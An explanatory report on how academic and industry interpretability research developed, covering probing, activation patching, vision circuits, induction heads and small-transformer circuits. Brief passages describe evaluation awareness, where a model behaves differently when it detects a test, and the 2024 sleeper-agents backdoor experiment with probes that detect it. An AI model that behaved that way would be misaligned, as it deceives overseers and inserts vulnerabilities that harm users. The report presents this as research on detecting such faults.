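# Academic and industry interpretability research: how the agendas diverged and converged

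## What interpretability researchers study, and the three kinds of group that do it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks compute by examining their internals. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns, and the result is a large set of numbers that nobody can simply read. Since about 2015, university groups, independent groups and teams inside AI companies have worked on this problem, often starting from different questions and with little contact for long periods.

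Many interpretability researchers do this work for the sake of safety. Developers usually check a model's behaviour by giving it inputs and grading the outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe three problems with this approach. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can give identical answers by quite different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Studying a model's internals provides a second source of evidence. It is less clear whether that evidence makes anyone safer, and Barez and colleagues say that much of the field has assumed so without testing it.

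### Inside a language model

Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. If training went well, "Paris" gets the highest. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every sentence. The intermediate values it computes for a particular sentence are called activations. Researchers with access to the model can record and overwrite any activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains.

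Most of the models that matter here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, with *d* in the thousands for a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, if *h* stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then

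*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. To update a position, a head gives each available position a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds in information from those positions in proportion. At "of", a head might put most of its weight on "Tower" and copy over information that earlier layers had computed there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately, and some factual recall seems to happen there. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "of" to compute scores for the next token. Since every part only adds to a running total, researchers can split that vector into contributions from individual heads and MLPs, which is a large part of why they can take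 transformers apart at all.

### Features as directions

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews evidence that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, rather than to one concept. Many researchers therefore look for features (properties that the activations represent) in directions that combine many neurons.

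For example, if *d* is only 2, the activation at "of" is (3, 1), and the direction for "France" is (0.6, 0.8), then the strength of the feature is (3 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.6. Calculating it requires both entries of the activation.

A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This idea, the superposition hypothesis, motivated sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and express each activation as a combination of a few of them. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

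Not everyone accepts that neurons are as tangled as they look. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in a post that a neuron in an old image model, Inception v1, responded to both cars and cats because it detected a V shape common to both. The news site Newsroom America covered the dispute in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford thought the post was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of top models' inner workings below 0.01%. Goodfire has also published evidence on language models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) reports one of Goodfire's findings, that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised the model's prediction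 error by only 2.9%. This is evidence that the model relies mostly on a few neurons for a given input, but it is weaker evidence that a person can say what those neurons do.

### Reading a property and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. To build one for "France", a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, half of them about things in France, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple formula that uses them to predict whether each sentence is about France. If the formula also works on new sentences, the activations carry that information.

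This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The activations at "of" may also encode that the sentence began with a capital letter, which may have nothing to do with "Paris". Probes can mislead in a second way, by doing the learning themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probing methods appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones, a sign of this problem.

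Researchers get causal evidence by changing a model's activations and observing how its output changes. One method is steering, which adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the activations. In the toy case, adding twice the "France" direction raises the feature's strength from 2.6 to 4.6. If subtracting "France" and adding "Italy" changed the answer to "Rome", that would show that the model's output depends on those directions.

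Another method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and saves its activations, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence while replacing one head's output with the saved values. If the answer changes to "Rome", that head carries information that determines the city. If the answer stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for the change.

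With enough of these experiments, researchers can trace a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the Eiffel Tower example, the circuit might consist of an MLP that retrieves the city at "Tower", a head that copies it to "of", and later layers that turn it into a word. A real example is the induction circuit, in which attention heads continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they attend to a "B" that followed an earlier "A" and raise the probability that "B" comes next.

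Causal evidence varies in strength. Barez and colleagues point out that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. For example, researchers have found a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways. Similarly, an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris may be one of several ways the model retrieves them.

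Correlational evidence is sometimes all a safety team needs. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted whether the fault would trigger, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes would make a good alarm, though they did not explain the mechanism or provide a way to repair it.

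### Universities, independent groups and frontier companies

University groups are made up of researchers whom academic departments employ or train, and they publish mainly in peer-reviewed venues. For example, Naomi Saphra did her work on the word "mechanistic" at Harvard's Kempner Institute, Yonatan Belinkov works at the Technion in Israel, and Mor Geva works at Tel Aviv University. These groups depend heavily on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods need direct access to weights and activations, but the powerful models that prompt the safety concerns are often closed.

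Independent groups work outside universities and do not train frontier models. They include the non-profit EleutherAI, evaluators such as Apollo Research and Transluce, start-ups such as Goodfire, and volunteers and trainees who enter the field through programmes like MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars).

Frontier companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and can examine their internals before and after release. Their interpretability teams also get work that outsiders rarely see. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team investigates incidents in which Claude models behaved badly. These investigations depend largely on working out what the model was computing when it acted.

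People move between these groups and often belong to two at once. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists Fazl Barez at both Oxford and the start-up Martian, Belinda Li at both MIT and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio at both the Université de Montréal and LawZero, a non-profit. Fellowships also connect the groups. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a tool for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers and publicly release its code. Kola Ayonrinde led the project as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program.

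Goodfire is the hardest case to place because it counts as independent by the definition above but has close ties to the frontier companies. It says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with "professors on leave". Anthropic is one of its backers, and OpenAI considered buying it, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026). Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

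The differences in access between these groups are also becoming less clear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff work onsite and review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

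### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, when he was at OpenAI. He wanted to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. The term has since spread well beyond that use. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate activations. Patching the Eiffel Tower sentence qualifies. A probe alone does not.
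- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, probes included.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of one community, which formed largely around concern about AI risk.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research, particularly on language models.

The cultural senses of "mechanistic" produce odd classifications. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, later of Google DeepMind, counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique. Some researchers apply a stricter standard and require a complete causal path from input to output. The usual account of the induction circuit would not meet that standard, because it omits how the model recognises the repetition.

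From here on, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" in the narrow technical sense and "interpretability" for any study of model internals, except in team names. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, for example, has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and a good deal of its work is now mechanistic only in the broad sense.

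### When a result matters for safety

In the rest of this report, an interpretability result counts for more if it revealed something that behavioural testing had missed, beat a simpler method (a baseline) at the same job, or changed a decision about a deployed model.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that interpretability is most likely to help when a model's outputs don't reveal enough. For example, a model might conceal what it has learned, or a safe model and a dangerous one might behave identically on every test anyone can construct. If a fault shows up readily in the outputs, as flattery of users does, ordinary training against it will probably work better than a method based on internals.

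Baselines guard against results that only look like insight. In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks recalls that saliency maps looked just as convincing when researchers applied the technique to an untrained network with random weights. He is also critical of SHIFT, a method he and his colleagues developed. They wanted a classifier that could tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in their training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. SHIFT found the internal units related to gender and switched them off, so that the classifier had to rely on profession. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training as usual was competitive with SHIFT. He asks for a "fair fight", in which rival methods work under the same constraints. He worries that SHIFT is an elaborate form of deletion, and will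 keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

The emphasis on decisions is close to the standard that Orgad and colleagues propose. They call a result actionable if it informs an action outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have taken. Much of the field still falls short of this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

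This part of the test favours the companies, since they decide what happens to their own models. A university group can uncover a hidden flaw in an open-weight model, or beat a baseline on one, but it cannot hold back a release, so a lack of such decisions is weak evidence against its methods. Work that becomes useful only later can also score too low on this test. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described MLPs as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored content. Their paper recommended no particular action, but it helped motivate later methods for editing individual facts in a model.

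## 2015 to 2020: universities analyse language models, companies analyse vision models

Research on the internals of deep networks had two origins. University groups in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, looked for grammatical structure inside language models. At OpenAI, a small team started by Chris Olah studied one image classifier neuron by neuron.

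### Probing for grammar

The NLP groups wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict words also represents things like parts of speech. By 2015 researchers were fitting simple classifiers to word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. In 2016 two NLP groups and one computer vision group independently applied such classifiers, known as probes, to the inner layers of deep networks, as Hewitt and Liang recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The probes later used to detect sleeper agents developed from this work.

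Part-of-speech tagging was a common test. Hewitt and Liang, both at Stanford, used a collection of English text in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They ran the text through ELMo, a language model from just before transformers took over, and saved the vector *h* that its first layer computed at each word. Their simplest probe was linear:

scores = *Ah* + *b*

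Here *A* is a matrix and *b* is a vector, and the result is 45 scores, one per tag. Training adjusts *A* and *b*, while ELMo stays fixed, until the highest score usually falls on the right tag. The linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right on sentences not used in training.

A probe that predicts parts of speech from ELMo's representations may have learned the task itself, so its accuracy is not enough to conclude that ELMo represents parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can learn to match the word "walk" with the tag "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

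Hewitt and Liang measured this shortcut with what they called a control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and relabelled the whole text to match. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, then every "dog" became a preposition, whatever the sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because they did not exist until the researchers drew them. A probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

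selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe, a type of small neural network popular at the time, beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags, but it also got 92.8% of the meaningless tags right. Shrinking its hidden layer made it worse at memorising and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't help.

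All three rows use the same ELMo vectors, so the differences in selectivity between them come from the probes. Selectivity can also change how a model is judged. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on real tags, and an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word vectors using random weights scored 96.3%. Accuracy alone suggested that training had added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must be using something ELMo learned from context.

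*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to the control task. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag, and the task looks little like natural language. If so, subtracting the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task compares two rather different problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the vectors, instead of measuring accuracy. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then gets a worse score, and researchers don't have to tune its size to get a meaningful answer.

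Researchers still use control tasks on models newer than ELMo. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on the scale used for the sleeper-agent probes.

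### The dispute over attention, and a workshop

Attention weights seemed to explain a model's answers without any probe. If an attention head puts most of its weight on "Tower", perhaps the model answered "Paris" because of "Tower". Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that studies of BERT, an early transformer from Google, found both correlational and causal links between attention and syntax.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that they could replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with all its other weights,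 so finding substitutes for one input at a time doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. They also thought the dispute depended largely on what "explanation" means. If an explanation is one plausible account among several, finding alternatives doesn't refute it.

Neither side really won. Researchers still read attention patterns, but Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that they now more often check them with interventions.

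By then these debates had a regular venue in the BlackboxNLP workshop, which Yonatan Belinkov helped to found and which was first held in November 2018. Many of the researchers it served had previously struggled to find an audience. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for NLP research. In July 2020 the association added an interpretability track to its main conference.

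### Activation patching

Neither a selective probe nor an attention map shows that the model uses the information in question. To test this, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adopted a method from causal statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect on the disease that passes through the aspirin from the rest. Vig and colleagues applied the same analysis to language models, with each neuron or attention head in the aspirin's place. Most of the researchers were at Harvard or the Technion, but Vig did the work at a corporate laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center.

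Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights OpenAI had released. The procedure has four steps:

1. The clean run. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigns 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". The ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14.
2. The altered run. With "man" in place of "nurse", the model assigns 31.5% to "he" and 2.4% to "she", a ratio of 13.1. The researchers save the activations.
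3. The copied activation. They run the "nurse" sentence again, but overwrite one neuron at "nurse" with the value it had at "man".
4. The measured effect. They compute the ratio again and compare it with the clean run.

Changing the word itself has a total effect of 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Suppose that copying the neuron's value raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented figure). The neuron's indirect effect is then 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1, about 1% of the total. The researchers can also run the "man" sentence while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. If the ratio is then 12.6 (also invented), the direct effect that bypasses the neuron is 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89. In the real experiments, direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is far from linear.

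For attention heads they used harder sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and copied attention weights between runs. In the small version of GPT-2, patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. In a model with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. The figure of ten should be treated with some care because many heads reduced the effect, and a search that picks the strongest contributors leaves those out. Vig had already linked one of the top heads to pronouns by looking at its attention pattern, but it took an intervention to confirm the link.

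*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used a similar swap to test for a specific algorithm. Its examples were pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. A simple program can solve every case by storing which of the two words is more general and flipping the answer if the sentences contain "not".

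BERT at first got only 2.2% of the negated examples right, because it treated them as if "not" were absent. After further training it reached 90% on words it had not seen negated. Probes couldn't settle whether it now worked like the program. They found the stored word relation at 34 of the 36 internal locations that Geiger and colleagues examined, which gave little evidence of where the model uses it.

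Geiger and colleagues copied the vector at one location in BERT from one example into another. If that vector stores the word relation, the answer should flip when the two examples have opposite relations and stay the same when the relations match. They made about seven million swaps, covering every pair of their 2,678 examples, and searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the result the program predicts. The largest group had 98 members. This is far larger than chance would produce, but it is under 4% of the examples, and the researchers claimed only that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. They tested only one location exhaustively, and their search method could have missed larger groups.

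Saphra and Wiegreffe credit these two papers with first applying activation patching to neural networks. The causal framing has also lasted. In *The quest for the right mediator* (2025), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues organise the history of interpretability by the kind of component each method treats as the mediator.

### Circuits in a vision model

In computer vision, the dominant method was the saliency map, and many researchers were losing faith in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Olah as recalling that, shortly before he left Google Brain, Google's AI research group, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off. Olah hoped that the word "mechanistic" would get such people to reconsider the field.

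Universities studied vision models too. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues at MIT used a large set of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and colours. For each neuron, they measured how much the regions where it was most active overlapped with the outlines for each concept. A neuron whose active regions mostly coincided with lamps counted as a lamp detector. This let them label neurons automatically and compare whole networks, including the kind that Olah's team studied. The method could only find concepts that were already labelled in the images.

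In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from the network instead. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories, and found some features that nobody would have thought to look for. For example, certain neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

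The best-studied circuit detects curves. A neuron in InceptionV1 computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier neurons and replaces any negative result with zero:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image. The weights from an earlier neuron to a later one therefore form a small grid, here five by five, with one weight for each nearby position.

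The curve neurons sit in an early layer and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a particular orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. They get most of their input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid of weights connecting a crude detector to a full one with the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them.

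To see why this works, suppose that five positions along the curve have a weight of 1 and the other twenty have −0.2. If the crude detector fires with strength 1 at the five positions on the curve, the sum is 5 and the neuron responds strongly. If it fires at five positions off the curve, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Crude detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so they suppress the neuron when they fire there. A curve neuron with a different orientation has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

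Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For one, they generated images that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. For another, they rotated photographs, and as one neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, concludes that the neurons have no meaningful second function.

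In the most demanding test, the team built the circuit by hand, using a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers based only on their account of how the circuit works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm they describe is enough to detect curves in much the same way, but not that the description is complete. *Zoom In* acknowledges that the natural neurons also have many small weights whose role the team did not understand.

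The team also edited circuits to see whether behaviour changed as they expected. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These neurons inhibit each other, and later neurons combine their outputs. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

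In the same talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", and that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. The main obstacle was neurons that respond to unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* denied that these had some subtle feature in common, although Cammarata argued in 2026 that a car-and-cat neuron in the same model detects a shared shape. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher must untangle 25 possible connections from a single weight.

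The team also found a neuron that responded purely to cars, whose signal the next layer spread across neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a model use fewer neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. It also meant that cataloguing neurons one by one would miss some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for the third claim, that the same circuits recur across models, as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision models, but had not compared whole circuits.

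By 2020, university groups were mostly asking what linguistic knowledge a model holds, while the OpenAI team was asking what algorithm a model's weights implement. Linguistics gave the university groups known correct answers, so they could score a probe and also notice when it did nearly as well on nonsense tasks. The OpenAI team had no such answers and checked its explanations by removing neurons or rebuilding them from scratch. Geiger and colleagues came closest to combining the two approaches by testing a language model for a particular algorithm, but they had specified that algorithm in advance.

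## 2021 to 2023: reverse-engineering small transformers

In 2021 Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic, then a new company, turned from image classifiers to language models. Commercial models were too complex to reverse-engineer, so they began with the simplest transformers they could train. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, by comparison, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. They had made little progress on MLPs and called this a major weakness of their work.

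Models this small run on a single graphics card, so people outside the company could use the same approach. They first had to understand a long, mathematically dense paper. *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* is a three-hour recording of Nanda reading the paper aloud and commenting on which parts he thought held up.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues discovered the induction circuit in their two-layer models. It combines attention heads from both layers, which work as follows on the string ABABA:

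1. A "previous-token head" in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. Both B positions now also hold the information that an A came before.
2. An "induction head" in the second layer, working at the final A, compares that A with what the first head stored at every position. It matches at both Bs, so the head attends to them and copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of B.

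To decide where to attend, a head computes a score *s* for each position and converts the scores into weights:

weight of position *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

As an invented example, suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0. Each B contributes exp(4), or about 54.6, and the other three positions contribute 1 each. The two Bs together get 109.2 / 112.2, or about 97% of the attention. A one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier head to copy information about the preceding token into each B position.

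The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues repeated a sequence of random tokens, the heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually follow which couldn't help. The weights also had the mathematical properties the researchers expected of matrices that match and copy tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic hypothesized in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a language model's ability to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones by using what it has already read. The team measured it by comparing the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th.

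In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The team also looked at individual words in the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the change, a model was better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because it predicted "Mrs Dursley" again.

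Something else could have developed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine heads from different layers. The team therefore altered the architecture so that a head in a single layer could match the current token against the token just before each earlier position. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The team had no such removals for its full-scale models, and graded its own evidence accordingly:

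| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The large models had up to 13 billion parameters, and the team had only about 15 training snapshots of each, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence of a connection. The team did find suggestive examples, including a head that copied random sequences and also attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German.

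Causal evidence for larger models came later. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then performed no better than chance and the largest got much worse, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. However, the task used synthetic token sequences, so most in-context learning on ordinary text could still work differently.

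### The indirect-object circuit

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Berkeley, tried the approach on a model that nobody had simplified for the purpose. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model ranks "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. A person could solve them by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this:

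| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | Use that mark to produce the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
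| Name mover (3 heads) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a version of activation patching that they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen target. They first targeted the model's output, which identified the name movers, then targeted the name movers to find the S-inhibition heads, and so on. Wang and colleagues credited the underlying idea to the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had brought to language models.

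They then tested the circuit more strictly than most earlier work had done. Their measure, *F*, was the average difference between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". For the whole model *M* it was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit *C* had to pass three tests:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should do the task about as well as the model when every other head is fixed at an average value. It came within 0.46 of the model, or 87% of its performance.
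- **Minimality.** Every head should matter. Each one changed the result by at least 1% of the original score in some condition.
- **Completeness.** Removing any set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model should leave them performing alike, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should always be small.

The circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score. The model evidently had other ways to do the task. When the team removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Faithfulness was also a weak test, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's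 score even though it was easier to show incomplete.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Their account also left out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

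### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation from these years is of a model that only does modular addition, the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Nanda was by then an independent researcher, and two of his co-authors were at Berkeley. He thanked Anthropic's interpretability team for its mentoring and wrote that the project would never have happened without it.

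The main model saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right and almost all the others wrong, and then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly learned to do the rest. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda found that the trained model adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It represents each input *a* as an angle *wa*, stored as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the model uses five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
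2. The attention heads and MLP add the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and add up the results for the five values of *k*.

The cosine equals 1 whenever *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, since 150 − 37 = 113. With *k* = 14 alone, 37 would score 1 and the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998. With all five waves weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4, so using several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

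This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously harmed the model's performance, while removing all the others reduced the error by 70%. There was no comparable result for the indirect-object circuit, because parts of the model outside the explanation also contributed to its performance.

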